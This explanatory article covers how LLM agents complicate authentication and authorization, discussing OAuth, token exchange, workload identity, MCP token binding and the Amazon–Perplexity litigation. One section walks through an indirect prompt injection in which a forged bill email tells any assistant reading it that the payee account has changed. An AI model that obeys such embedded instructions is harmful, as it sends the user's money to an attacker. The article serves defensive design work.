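# Why LLM agents complicate authentication: several trust relationships, stored credentials and decisions made by a model

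## How web services check identity and permission, and what an agent changes

Before a web service acts on a request, it has to check who sent it and whether the sender is allowed to do what it asks. Banks, mail providers and shops have long done this with passwords and login sessions and, since the late 2000s, with tokens that let one application use an account held at another. These methods were designed for people using browsers and for programs whose behaviour a developer had written in advance. An LLM agent differs from both because it is software in which a large language model (LLM), a system trained to continue text, chooses actions, such as calls to online services, to pursue a user's goal.

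Suppose a user tells an assistant of this kind to "pay the electricity bill that came by email". The assistant has to open the user's mailbox, find the utility company's message, read the amount and the account to pay, and send a payment order to the user's bank. Only the bank moves money, and it receives neither the email nor the user's instruction to the assistant.

### Identity, permission and enforcement

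Authentication means establishing which principal is making a request. A principal is any party that a service can identify and hold to account, whether a person, an organisation, an agent or another service. Authorization means deciding whether that principal may do what it asks. Both rely on credentials, meaning anything that proves identity or carries permission. Examples are passwords, API keys (secret strings that programs send with their requests), session cookies (strings that a browser keeps after login) and tokens. Enforcement is the code that applies the authorization decision to each incoming request and rejects those that fail.

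Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, distinguish authentication, authorization and enforcement because each fails in a different way. If a thief logs in to a bank with a customer's stolen password, authentication has failed, and every later check, though it runs correctly, treats the thief as the customer. If the bank has given a junior clerk's account the right to approve large loans, authorization has failed, because the clerk's login is genuine but the rule is wrong. Enforcement fails if the bank has a rule that customers may see only their own statements, but the statements page shows the statement for whatever account number appears in the web address without checking the rule. A stronger login would prevent only the first of these failures.

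### An ordinary OAuth grant

OAuth is the standard that lets users give an application access to an account without sharing the password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with sharing passwords. The application had to store the password, typically in readable form, and could then do far more than its job required. Users could revoke one application's access only by changing the password, which revoked access for all the others too. A break-in at any one application exposed the whole account.

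OAuth instead gives the application its own credential. Suppose a user wants to connect a conventional bill-payment website to a bank account. The standard distinguishes four roles: the user is the "resource owner", the website is the "client", the bank's payment interface is the "resource server", and the part of the bank that handles logins and permissions is the "authorization server". In the most common form of the grant, they interact as follows.

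1. The website sends the user's browser to the authorization server. The request carries the website's identifier, a return address and the scopes it wants. A scope is a label for a kind of operation that a token permits, such as reading balances or making payments.
2. The authorization server logs the user in and shows a consent screen with the website's name and the access it is asking for. The user types the password here, at the bank, and the website never receives it.
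3. If the user agrees, the authorization server sends the browser back to the website with an authorization code. The code works once, and Hardt recommends a lifetime of ten minutes at most. If someone presents it a second time, the server must refuse and should cancel any tokens it has already issued for that code.
4. The website sends the code straight from its own server to the authorization server and proves its own identity as it does so. Because of this detour the access token never passes through the browser.
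5. The authorization server checks that it issued the code to this website and that the return address matches. It then issues an access token with an expiry time (3,600 seconds in the standard's example) and, if it chooses, a refresh token.
6. The website attaches the access token to every request it makes to the payment interface. When the token expires, the website trades the refresh token for a new one, and the user need not be there. The refresh token goes only to the authorization server, never to the payment interface.

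The access token is usually a bearer token. In the part of the standard that covers such tokens, Jones and Hardt (2012) explain that any holder can use the token in every way that any other holder can, without proving possession of a cryptographic key. Someone who steals the token therefore needs nothing else to use it. For the same reason, Jones and Hardt advise against putting tokens in web addresses, which servers tend to write to their logs.

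### What the bank learns from a token

Some access tokens are opaque strings that the resource server looks up. Others carry signed fields that the server can read directly. Bertocci's *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* standardises this second kind. The fields identify the issuer, the user, the application, the service the token is meant for (its "audience"), the times of issue and expiry and, usually, the scopes. Some tokens also name a separate party acting for the user. The receiving service must verify the signature, the audience and the expiry time. If a service skips the audience check, an attacker can gain access to it with a token made for a different service, which Jones and Hardt call token redirect.

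The error codes reflect the same distinction. A service returns a 401 ("invalid token") if the token is expired or forged, and a 403 ("insufficient scope") if the token is genuine but lacks the necessary scope.

An access token leaves out several things a bank might want to know, including whether the user is present. The guide *Authorization vs Authentication* compares the token to a hotel key card, which opens the room without identifying the guest or showing how the front desk checked them in. Bertocci's format has optional fields for the time and method of login, but their values stay the same through every refresh, so a token issued a minute ago may come from a login months earlier. Brady points out in *OAuth is Not Authentication* that there may never have been a user, since programs can also obtain tokens on their own behalf. The token also doesn't establish what the user is entitled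 to do. In *OAuth is Not User Authorization*, Brady notes that an application may hold a valid token to act for someone who has no right to the action in question. The bank still has to check that the account belongs to the user.

For payments, the largest gap is that scopes do not specify the transaction. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes a scope as permitting the operation "pay" without naming a payee or an amount. A token with a payments scope therefore allows both a payment of 84 euros to the utility company and a payment of 840 euros to a stranger. A spending limit narrows this gap but does not close it. The same paper observes that if the limit is $500 and the instruction is to pay $100, a payment of $499 breaks no rule that the bank can see.

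This gap does little harm on the bill-payment website because the user types the payee and the amount into a form, and the website's code copies them into the request.

### Assumptions behind the grant

That small observation carries a good deal of weight, because OAuth leaves much of the safety of the arrangement to the application.

A person is present at login and reads the consent screen. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, describe OAuth as built for humans at browsers and adequate for a single step of delegation, from user to application. OAuth also covers cases where no person is present, through refresh tokens and through a grant for programs that act on their own behalf. But an application using a refresh token relies on a decision that a person made earlier, which is acceptable only if the application keeps doing what that person had in mind.

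Ordinary access models expect an authenticated program to keep to its defined logic, according to *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorization in agent interactions. A program will do so if its code fixes which requests it can make. Developers write those paths, test them and can inspect them afterwards. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a whitepaper for the OpenID Foundation, notes that users' button clicks, menu choices and submitted forms amount to a clear grant of intent that an auditor can check later.

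The application also keeps its secrets where user content does not reach them. In Hardt's standard, a web application stores its tokens on the web server, where the user cannot access them. The standard is less strict about programs that run on the user's own device, where the user can get at the credentials. Even there, a conventional mail program stores the token separately from the text of a message, and no wording in the message will make the program print the token.

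### How an agent works

An agent runs in a loop. The model reads its context, which is all the text it receives before its next output: the developer's instructions, the conversation with the user, documents, tool descriptions and the results of earlier steps. It then writes a structured request to use a tool, such as a mail search for the utility company's name. Ordinary software around the model, called the host, carries out the request and adds the result to the context. The loop repeats until the model produces a final answer.

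The tools often come from tool servers, which are services that offer operations to agents. Many of these servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting agents to tools. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share taking actions.

The loop might run four times to pay the electricity bill. The model requests a search of the mailbox, then the full text of one message. It copies an amount and an account number from that text into a call to the bank's payment tool. It then reads the bank's confirmation and tells the user the bill is paid.

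The model reads everything in its context, so secrets placed there can get mixed with other content. A careful host keeps the bank token from the model by attaching it to the outgoing request itself, but nothing requires the host to do this. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an agent to book a flight within a budget and pastes credit card details into the context. The card number then sits alongside text from travel websites, and the agent stays within budget only if the model follows that instruction. South, Marro and colleagues would prefer the booking service to store the card and enforce a spending limit. The protocols give limited help. OAuth 2.1, the revision of the standard, and MCP's authorization rules both use bearer tokens by default, according to *Agent Authenticator* (2026), and neither specifies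 where the application should keep its keys.

When a model chooses the tool calls, the developer's code no longer fixes which requests are sent. The developer still decides which tools exist, so an assistant with no payment tool and no other route to the bank cannot pay anyone. But within that set, the model picks the operation and fills in the payee and the amount. Otsuka and colleagues stress that a model can give different outputs for the same input, so proof of an agent's identity does not guarantee what it will request next. This randomness is probably a smaller problem than the model's dependence on text written by other people. Even a model that always gave the same output for the same text would pay a different account if the sender of an email put a different account number in it.

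An agent that reads each result and then acts again breaks the assumption that a person is present for the decision that matters. The user approved "read mail" and "make payments" on consent screens, perhaps months ago, and has now typed one sentence. What that sentence permits depends on messages the user may not have opened. The mailbox might hold two bills, or a bill followed by a reminder for an amount the user has already paid. A form would have made the user pick one, but the agent has to infer which one the user meant. South names this ambiguity in instructions as a main reason why agents need new authentication and authorization models.

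The mailbox adds another difficulty because the agent needs permission to use it and also reads text in it that strangers wrote. Anyone who knows the user's address can put text in the model's context by sending an email.

### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Prompt injection means placing text where a model will read it in order to change what the model does. Researchers call the attack indirect when the text arrives inside an email, a web page or a tool result. An injected instruction may be present without having any effect. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) counts an attack as successful only when the model follows the injected instruction instead of the user's task.

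Models are open to this because they receive commands and data through a single channel. Conventional software can keep the two separate. For example, the standard defence against SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command, is to send the command and the user's text to the database separately. With a language model, the host joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the email into one sequence of tokens (here, word fragments), and the model converts each token into a list of numbers. The word "pay" gets the same numbers whether it comes from the user or from a stranger's email, with no tag for its origin. Developers mark off untrusted passages with delimiters and role labels, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates these as useful practice that creates no hard boundary,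 since the markers are also text that the model must interpret. Training a model to respect them helps only so far. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls most current methods best-effort heuristics and reports that attackers can still trick models trained this way.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, present this as an impossibility result. Suppose an ideal observer sees one of the model's internal representations and must guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, each being equally likely. The observer's lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV), where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text produce identical distributions of representations and 1 if the distributions never overlap. With a TV of 0.9, the observer would be wrong 5% of the time. The distributions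 clearly overlap for single tokens, because instructions and emails share a vocabulary. For later layers, where each representation also reflects the surrounding text, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap without deriving it, so the result is weaker than the abstract suggests. The result also rules out only a perfect guarantee from within the model. It does not cover designs that process trusted and untrusted text separately, or that let a program outside the model decide whether to allow a tool call.

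The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is, as ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* reported. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* tells designers to treat a system built on a language model as "inherently confusable" and to manage the remaining risk on an ongoing basis.

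In the electricity example, the attacker only needs to send an email that looks like the utility company's bill. The email includes a line, addressed to any assistant processing it, saying that the company has moved to a new bank account. If the model accepts this, it fills in the new account number and the host sends the payment order with the user's own token. Security engineers call an assistant misused in this way a confused deputy. The bank then pays the attacker because the order passes all its checks: the token's signature, audience, expiry time and payments scope are valid, and the user owns the account and has enough money in it.

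## The parties an agent deals with and what each must verify

For the forged bill, the bank checked its own customer, its own token and the account balance, but it could not see most of the other parties involved in the payment. The user talks to an assistant run by a company, the operator. The operator sends the model's context to a model provider, often a different firm. The assistant reads mail through one tool server and pays through another, which calls the bank. This arrangement is ordinary for agents that use MCP. Tabata (2026) notes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that a typical deployment involves more than a user and one application, and that its authorization relationships can cross organisational boundaries.

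In each pair, both sides have something to check. In the table, a passkey is a login key that stays on the user's device, and a certificate is a signed statement that ties a website or program to a cryptographic key.

| Relationship | What the two sides need to know | Usual credential | What can happen without the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| User and agent | The assistant is genuine, and the account holder is giving the instructions | App signature or website certificate; the user's login to the assistant | A fake assistant collects passwords, or a stranger at an unlocked laptop makes payments |
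| User and service (the bank) | The website is the bank's, and the person granting access owns the account | Bank's certificate; password or passkey | The bank issues a token for someone else's account |
| Agent and service | Which application is calling, and for which customer | The application's own key; an access token | The bank cannot tell the agent from the user, or block one without the other |
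| Agent and tool server | The agent has reached the right server, and the token is meant for that server | Server's certificate; an access token that names the server | A token for the mail server also works at the payment server |
| Operator and model provider | Which customer is calling, and whether the replies really come from the provider | API key or short-lived credential; provider's certificate | A thief runs up the operator's bill, or an impostor writes the tool calls |

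The model provider, in the bottom row, is easy to overlook because it has no account at the bank and never handles the bank token. But it receives the user's mail as context, and its replies determine which tool calls the host makes. An impostor answering in the provider's place could write a payment order without stealing a credential, and the host would send the order with the user's token attached. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, lists the model among the parties that authenticate the agent. It is at least as important for the agent to authenticate the model.

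### The Triangle of Trust

The Triangle of Trust, a model included in the survey by Otsuka and colleagues, covers only the top three rows of the table: user and agent, user and service, and agent and service. Each pair must establish trust separately. An agent may not act at a service based only on the user's relationship with that service, because the service must first verify the agent.

The claim that one link cannot stand in for another has to be read as a rule for building such systems, because it does not describe current practice. Otsuka and colleagues themselves report that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities. The rest run them on shared API keys (45.6%) or on a person's credentials. A user can also give an assistant their bank password, and the bank will let the assistant in unless it notices something odd. The rule can be tested by checking what breaks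 when one link does stand in for another.

If the assistant logs in to the bank with the user's password, the electricity payment goes through, but the bank cannot tell the assistant from the customer. It therefore cannot set a lower limit for the assistant than for the customer, and if the assistant starts sending strange orders, the bank can stop it only by locking the customer out too. If the money goes to the attacker, the bank's log will show that the customer sent it.

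Kasselman and colleagues say that a confirmation inside the agent's own interface does not count as authorization until the authorization server has issued a grant for it. A bank therefore cannot rely on an assistant's report that the user pressed "approve", even if it knows the assistant well. One way to get the grant is Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), a protocol in which the bank sends a prompt to the user's phone and waits for the answer there, so that a faulty or manipulated assistant cannot invent the user's approval. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that CIBA can keep up with the volume of agents' actions. Even in a single household, a prompt for every step would remove much of the reason for having an assistant.

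The bank also cannot check one of the links at all. Even after verifying both the customer and the assistant, it may not know who typed the instruction. If a flatmate finds the laptop unlocked and asks the assistant to pay a different bill, everything the bank can see is in order. Only the operator can notice, so the bank has to rely on the operator's login and on how long the operator lets a session stay open. No party sees all three of the independent links that the model requires.

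It isn't obvious why a service should have to verify an agent when a web browser needs no identity of its own. In online banking, the browser holds the user's session cookie, sends every request to the bank and can fill in an address or a card number on its own, yet the bank does not authenticate the browser. The browser does send a user-agent string, which names the software, but any program can send any string.

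A person using a browser chooses the payee and sees the page before submitting it, whereas an agent leaves the choice to a model. The difference is one of degree, since people also submit forms that the browser filled in and that they barely read. Giving the agent its own identity would not remove the difference, because a bank that knows which assistant is calling still doesn't know whether the user intended this payee.

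An identity for the assistant lets the bank treat it differently from its user, for example by setting a lower limit or giving it a separate entry in the log. The triangle is therefore more convincing as a condition for accountability than as a condition for access. It also has a drawback, because a service that can recognise an agent can turn it away even when the service's own customer wants to use it.

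### Agents as workloads

If agents are to have identities that services can check, someone has to issue them. According to Otsuka and colleagues, the dominant approach among standards bodies is to treat an agent as a workload, meaning a running program that has to identify itself to other programs, such as a server process that calls a database. Kasselman and colleagues, who work at AWS, OpenAI, Okta and three other companies, define an agent as a workload that repeatedly consults a language model and calls tools until the model or the program's own logic ends the task. They aim to show how existing standards for workloads and for OAuth fit together, without proposing a new protocol.

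Under the revision of 6 July 2026, every agent has exactly one identifier, an address-like string made up of a trust domain (the operator's, for instance) and usually a path within it. The identifier alone proves nothing, so the agent also receives a credential that ties the identifier to a cryptographic key. Before issuing the credential, a provisioning service can examine the program requesting it. SPIRE, the reference software for one of the standards in the draft, checks details such as the system account that runs the process and the fingerprint of its container image (the packaged copy of the software). Another program on the same machine therefore can't get the assistant's credential just by asking for it. The credential expires soon after it is issued, and the system renews it automatically.

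The agent then has to prove that it holds the key. It can do this while opening an encrypted connection in which both ends present certificates. If a proxy sits between the assistant and the bank, this method no longer works end to end, because the proxy closes one connection and opens another. The agent can instead sign each message. A thief could use a copied bearer token for a different payment, but not a copied signature, because the signature covers details of the request. The thief could still try to send the same signed message twice, so Kasselman and colleagues recommend short lifetimes and one-time identifiers.

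Static API keys have none of these properties. In their draft, Kasselman and colleagues call them an antipattern for agents because a key works for anyone who has it, identifies nobody and typically stays valid for a long time. They therefore reject the shared keys that 45.6% of organisations use.

The draft keeps the ordinary OAuth grant for obtaining the user's permission, because the agent's identity alone does not establish it. The resulting token identifies both the agent and the user. Keeping the two separate matters even more when agents hand work to other agents. The draft also forbids giving the language model access to any credential.

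Otsuka and colleagues report that Block, a payments company, already runs workload identity and OAuth together in production. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a draft from an author at Anthropic, adapts the framework to platforms that host many agents for each customer. The bank would decide once to trust the platform's published keys for a given customer. Each agent would then present a statement signed by the platform and receive an access token in return. An agent's identifier is never reused for another agent, so an old log entry cannot later point to the wrong one.

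None of this is a finished standard. By September 2026 the IETF's working group on workload identity had adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own document, called AIMS (Agent Identity Management System). Adoption means the group will develop the text, which may still change a good deal. In April, Otsuka and colleagues had complained that the security considerations section read "TODO Security". The July revision fills that section mainly by referring readers to the standards the draft combines.

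The larger limit of workload identity is that current mechanisms authenticate the container and not the content, as Otsuka and colleagues observe. The assistant's signature on the payment to the attacker is therefore valid. Kasselman and colleagues also exclude from their scope the step that turns "pay the electricity bill" into a request for particular permissions.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addressed the subject in February 2026 with a concept paper from its cybersecurity centre and a standards initiative for agents from its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Otsuka and colleagues, the concept paper covers authentication, authorization, governance, prompt injection and non-repudiation (evidence that prevents a party from later denying what it did). The paper contains no implementation guidance.

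### Binding a token to one tool server

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), in the revision of 28 July, applies OAuth to tool servers that agents reach over HTTP, the protocol that websites use. The agent's client software takes the role that the bill-payment website has in the ordinary grant, and the tool server takes the role of the bank's payment interface. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, explains that the tool server checks the token and also applies its own policy to each call.

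Two requirements tie each token to a single tool server. The client must name the server it wants to use in a "resource" field, both when it requests authorization and when it requests the token. The tool server must confirm that the authorization server issued the token specifically for it. The Model Context Protocol specification adds that this binding works only where the authorization server supports it.

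In the electricity example, the assistant holds one token for the mail tool server and another for the payment tool server. Suppose a small firm runs the mail server and an attacker has broken into it. Every time the assistant searches the mailbox, the attacker receives a valid token, which he sends to the payment server. If that server checks only the signature and expiry time, it accepts the token, and the token's scopes determine whether the attacker can move money. If it also checks the audience, it sees that the token was issued for the mail server and rejects it. Jones and Hardt warned of this attack, called token redirect, in 2012. An assistant may present tokens to a dozen servers in an afternoon.

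The Model Context Protocol documentation explicitly forbids the payment tool server from passing the assistant's token along to the bank, a practice known as token passthrough, though this would be the easiest way to reach the bank. The token's audience field names the tool server, so the bank can accept the token only by ignoring that field, and a bank that ignores it will also accept tokens meant for other servers. The bank would also mistake the tool server's request for the assistant's, because the token identifies the assistant. Kasselman and colleagues add that forwarding tokens makes theft more likely and lets an attacker move from one system to the next.

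The payment tool server should exchange the token it received at an authorization server for a new one that names the bank. If the bank has its own authorization server, the exchange takes two steps. The first server issues a signed grant, and the bank's server converts the grant into a token. Within a tool server made up of several smaller programs, Kasselman and colleagues recommend a still narrower token that fixes transaction details such as the amount. An attacker who finds one in a log file cannot use it for a larger payment.

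Audience checks limit the damage from a malicious server but don't eliminate it. An attacker who controls the payment tool server receives tokens that properly name that server and can exchange them for tokens that properly name the bank. Otsuka and colleagues also criticize MCP because an agent that authenticates to a server implicitly gains access to every tool on it, and because a tool call contains no reference to the consent that justified it. The criticism about access seems somewhat too strong, since a server can use scopes and local policy to refuse particular calls, though its operator decides how strictly to do so. Audience checks do not address the missing reference to consent.

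Authorization is optional in MCP, and under the specification, servers that communicate through a program's standard input and output, as local tools do, should not follow its authorization rules. WorkOS (2026), which sells login software, writes that developers still widely omit the resource field, mandatory since June 2025, and the audience check.

A client's identity may reveal little about it even when the developers follow every rule. An agent may connect to a tool server for the first time in the middle of a task, without having registered beforehand. The current revision handles this with Client ID Metadata Documents, in which the client's identifier is a web address where it publishes its own name and return addresses. The authorization server can check which address the client is using, but not whether the agent behind it is any good, so it has "independently verified" the agent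 only to that extent.

### When the user agrees and the service refuses

All these rules depend on the service being willing to deal with the agent. Amazon was unwilling to deal with the assistant in Comet, a web browser that the AI company Perplexity released in 2025, and the dispute went to court. The fullest account of the facts is in the opinion that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, issued on 4 August 2026 in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*.

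Comet runs on the user's own computer. A user who has logged in to Amazon can ask its assistant to find a product. The assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on how to navigate the site. Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before the release that it would not permit this, and repeated this afterwards. Amazon mainly wanted a user-agent string that would reveal when the assistant was active, so that it could block the assistant, but Perplexity chose not to send one.

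Amazon alleges in its complaint that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it within 24 hours, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. The parties dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the user-agent string after the first block.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and its Californian counterpart. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) quotes Amazon comparing Perplexity to a trespasser who uses code instead of a lockpick. Perplexity called the threat of legal action bullying. It said Amazon wanted to suppress a competitor that undermines its advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

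On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction that barred Perplexity from using AI agents on Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data they had collected. The judge found strong evidence that Perplexity was entering customers' password-protected accounts with the customer's permission but without Amazon's. On this reasoning, the user's consent does not replace the service's. Chesney relied on *Power Ventures*, an earlier case in which the Ninth Circuit held a company liable because it kept sending messages through Facebook, with its users' permission, after Facebook told it to stop. The appeals court suspended Chesney's order during the appeal.

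On appeal, Perplexity argued that none of its computers had ever contacted Amazon's, because Amazon's pages went to the user's machine and only screenshots of them went on to Perplexity. It compared Comet to Safari, which can also fill in a customer's address and payment details at checkout, and said the software has no intent apart from the user's. Amazon replied that Safari displays pages passively, while Comet's assistant navigates the store by itself on directions from Perplexity's servers, so its actions are Perplexity's. According to a news report carried by Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested another comparison at the June hearing, in which the user hands Perplexity the key and Perplexity walks in. Tung added that much of the case depended on finding the right analogy.

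The Ninth Circuit sided with Perplexity and set the injunction aside. The anti-hacking law applies to "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization, which means a person, and the court held that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". It also held that Perplexity did not enter Amazon's computers with that tool, because receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not by themselves amount to entry. The user had accessed Amazon, with the assistant's help. Courts must read ambiguous criminal statutes in the defendant's favour, and the judges also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users of Comet criminally liable for assisting an intrusion. They found Amazon's security evidence weak. Only one of the risks in its expert's declaration involved a shopping website, and that website was not Amazon.

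So the court accepted the browser comparison, or something close to it, but only in interpreting one word of a statute as it applied to one product. It acknowledged that the assistant does more than collect data passively, and it left open whether, on other facts, Perplexity might control the assistant closely enough that Perplexity itself would count as entering Amazon's servers. The software's design could therefore matter a great deal. If the electricity assistant ran on its operator's machines and logged in to the bank from there, the operator's computers would contact the bank directly, and the main fact the court relied on would be absent.

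Amazon asked for a rehearing in August, arguing that website owners are best placed to set the terms on which AI agents may enter their systems (MLex, 2026). The appeals court left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case continues in the lower court because the appeal concerned only the preliminary injunction. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

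The turn to contract follows a footnote in which the Ninth Circuit said that Amazon could still regulate access through the terms of service that bind its users. Amazon was already doing this with another agent. The day before the new complaint, it began blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating conditions they had agreed to.

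According to Constantin, Amazon objects that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that users' passwords go into secure storage, where the agent can use them without seeing them. Even if that is true, it addresses only the concern about passwords, and Amazon would still be dealing with an agent it had not agreed to admit.

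Amazon blocked Muse, so a service can sometimes recognise an agent that does not announce itself. The alleged 24-hour workaround in Comet suggests that such a block may not last. The workload credentials in the IETF draft would help little, because they let an agent prove its identity but cannot make it do so while it works inside the user's own logged-in browser. A bank that wants to keep assistants out is in the same position as Amazon. It can forbid them in its terms, but a customer who asked an assistant to pay the electricity bill would then be the one in breach.

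## Acting as the user and acting on the user's behalf

A bank that gives the assistant access has to decide in whose name to record the payment. An order to pay the utility company 84 euros can reach the bank as the customer's own order, as an order the assistant sends for the customer, or as one the assistant sends on its own authority. The money moves in every case, but the record matters later if the customer disputes the payment or the bank wants to stop the assistant.

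*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a 2020 standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines these cases. A party that impersonates another has all of the other's rights within some context, and nobody in that context can tell the two apart. The assistant impersonates the user when it logs in with the user's password or session cookie, or when it uses a new token that names only the user, even if that token expires quickly or works only once. The service that receives the token need not know about the arrangement, though the server that issued it may.

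With delegation, the assistant keeps its own identity. The bank knows that the assistant is acting and that the user has given it some of their rights. If the assistant acts on its own behalf, it uses its own rights, which is neither delegation nor impersonation. This would be odd for a household bill, since the money is the user's, but a company might well give an accounts agent its own permission to pay bills from a company account.

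### The same payment in the bank's log

| How the assistant acts | Credential | Whose authority the log shows | Who sent the order, according to the log | What the log leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | The user's password or session, or a token naming only the user | The user's | The user | That software chose the payee |
| Delegation | A token naming the user and the assistant | The user's | The assistant | Whether the user wanted this payee |
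| Own identity | The assistant's own credential | The assistant's | The assistant | Who asked for the payment |

According to Kasselman and colleagues, an audit record must include the agent's authenticated identifier, the user it acts for (if any), the action and the decision on it, and the time. Under impersonation, the bank cannot fill in the agent's identifier. South reports that this is common today and that services often log an agent's call exactly as they log the user's own.

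After the forged bill succeeds, a bank that recorded which assistant sent each order can look up every order that assistant sent for other customers and check whether any went to the attacker's account. If the bank recorded only the customers, it has no such list to start from.

An ordinary OAuth token falls somewhere between impersonation and delegation. Tokens in Bertocci's format identify the application as well as the user, and Kasselman and colleagues use the application field for the agent's identity. For these tokens, WorkOS's *OAuth's On-Behalf-Of flow for AI agents* (2026) goes too far in claiming that a service receiving an ordinary OAuth token cannot tell the agent from the user. The application field is enough if the application and the agent are the same thing, but if the user reaches the assistant through a chat program that hosts twenty agents, the field may identify only the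 chat program.

WorkOS describes a proposed extension to OAuth that distinguishes an agent acting on a user's behalf from one acting as the user. The application names a particular agent when it asks for access, and the consent screen shows that name to the user. The agent then proves its identity before the server issues a token that names the user, the application and the agent. The IETF's OAuth group had not adopted the draft, last revised in August 2025, when WorkOS wrote about it in April 2026.

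Some agents do not fit into one row of the table. South points out that the same agent may switch between working for a user and working independently. A shared agent is harder still. If three flatmates with different rights over a household account give instructions to one assistant in a group chat, the bank needs to know whose rights apply to each instruction. South found no widely used protocol that supports this.

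Impersonation also persists because older services support nothing else. South suggests putting a gateway in front of these services. The gateway checks a token that names both the user and the agent, then sends the service the ordinary API key it requires. The service's log shows only the gateway's key, so an investigator also needs the gateway's log, which names the user and the agent, to reconstruct the payment.

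### Exchanging one token for another

Token exchange is the standard way to obtain a token that names two parties. In the electricity example, the exchange could run as follows.

1. The software around the assistant sends the authorization server a "subject token", which identifies the user. It also names the service it wants to call and the scopes it wants.
2. It adds an "actor token", which identifies the assistant. Without this second token, according to Jones and colleagues, the result can only be impersonation.
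3. The server verifies both tokens. The subject token may contain a field called "may_act", which names a party allowed to act for the user, and the server can check that the assistant is that party.
4. The server issues a new token for the bank. Its own policy determines whether the token names both parties, so sending an actor token does not guarantee delegation.

The server should also authenticate whoever makes the request. Jones and colleagues warn that otherwise a thief with one stolen token can exchange it for others.

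Leaving out the time fields, the new token might contain the following:

```
{
  "iss": "bank-login",
  "aud": "bank-payments",
  "sub": "user-4821",
  "act": { "sub": "assistant" },
  "scope": "payments:create"
}
```

The "iss" and "aud" fields hold the issuer and the audience. The "sub" field, short for subject, names the user who owns the account. The "act" field names the actor, here the assistant. If the server left out the "act" field, the token would be an impersonation token, and the bank would treat the order as the user's own.

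An assistant can also hand work to other agents. Suppose it passes the bill to a specialised bills agent, which in turn asks a payment agent to send the order. Each exchange can place the earlier actor inside the new one:

```
"sub": "user-4821",
"act": {
  "sub": "payment-agent",
  "act": {
    "sub": "bills-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "assistant" }
  }
}
```

The outermost actor is the one calling the bank now, and the innermost acted first. The user stays in the "sub" field throughout.

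The standard by Jones and colleagues allows a service to consider only the token's main fields and the current actor when it decides on access. Earlier actors in the chain are "informational only". If the bank learns that an attacker has taken over the bills agent, it may not use the token's inner fields to refuse orders that came through that agent. It would have to block the payment agent altogether or rely on the authorization server to stop issuing such tokens.

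The bank also has to trust the issuer to record the chain accurately. One signature covers the whole token, so the bank can verify that the issuer wrote the list of actors, but it has no separate proof from each agent. South wants the service at the end of the chain to be able to verify every step back to the user cryptographically, even where the agents belong to different organisations.

Two drafts from 2026 try to fill the gap. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard permits nested actors without common rules for preserving, extending or validating the chain. It defines six profiles, some of which reveal only part of the chain. This can be reasonable, since a full list tells the bank which other companies' agents its customer uses. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026)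 addresses the lack of a consistent way to represent the actor across different kinds of token, because of which the information can get lost when one kind is converted into another.

### Passing on less authority at each step

Attenuation means narrowing a permission each time an agent passes it on. In the electricity example, the scopes at the bank could shrink like this:

- The assistant holds `balances:read`, `statements:read` and `payments:create`.
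- The bills agent receives `statements:read` and `payments:create`, because it has to check whether the user has already paid the bill.
- The payment agent receives only `payments:create`.

An attacker who takes over the payment agent cannot read the user's statements, because the agent's token lacks that scope and a server that enforces attenuation will not add it during an exchange. But the two steps did not narrow `payments:create`, so the attacker can still pay anyone any amount within the account's limits.

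WorkOS describes the narrowing as built in, because the new token carries only what the user, the agent and the service all permit, so every step yields a more constrained token. The standard says only that a new token might have a narrower scope, and the exchange leaves the scopes unchanged in both of the standard's fully worked examples. Whether authority shrinks therefore depends on the server's policy and on whether the delegating agent requests less authority than it has.

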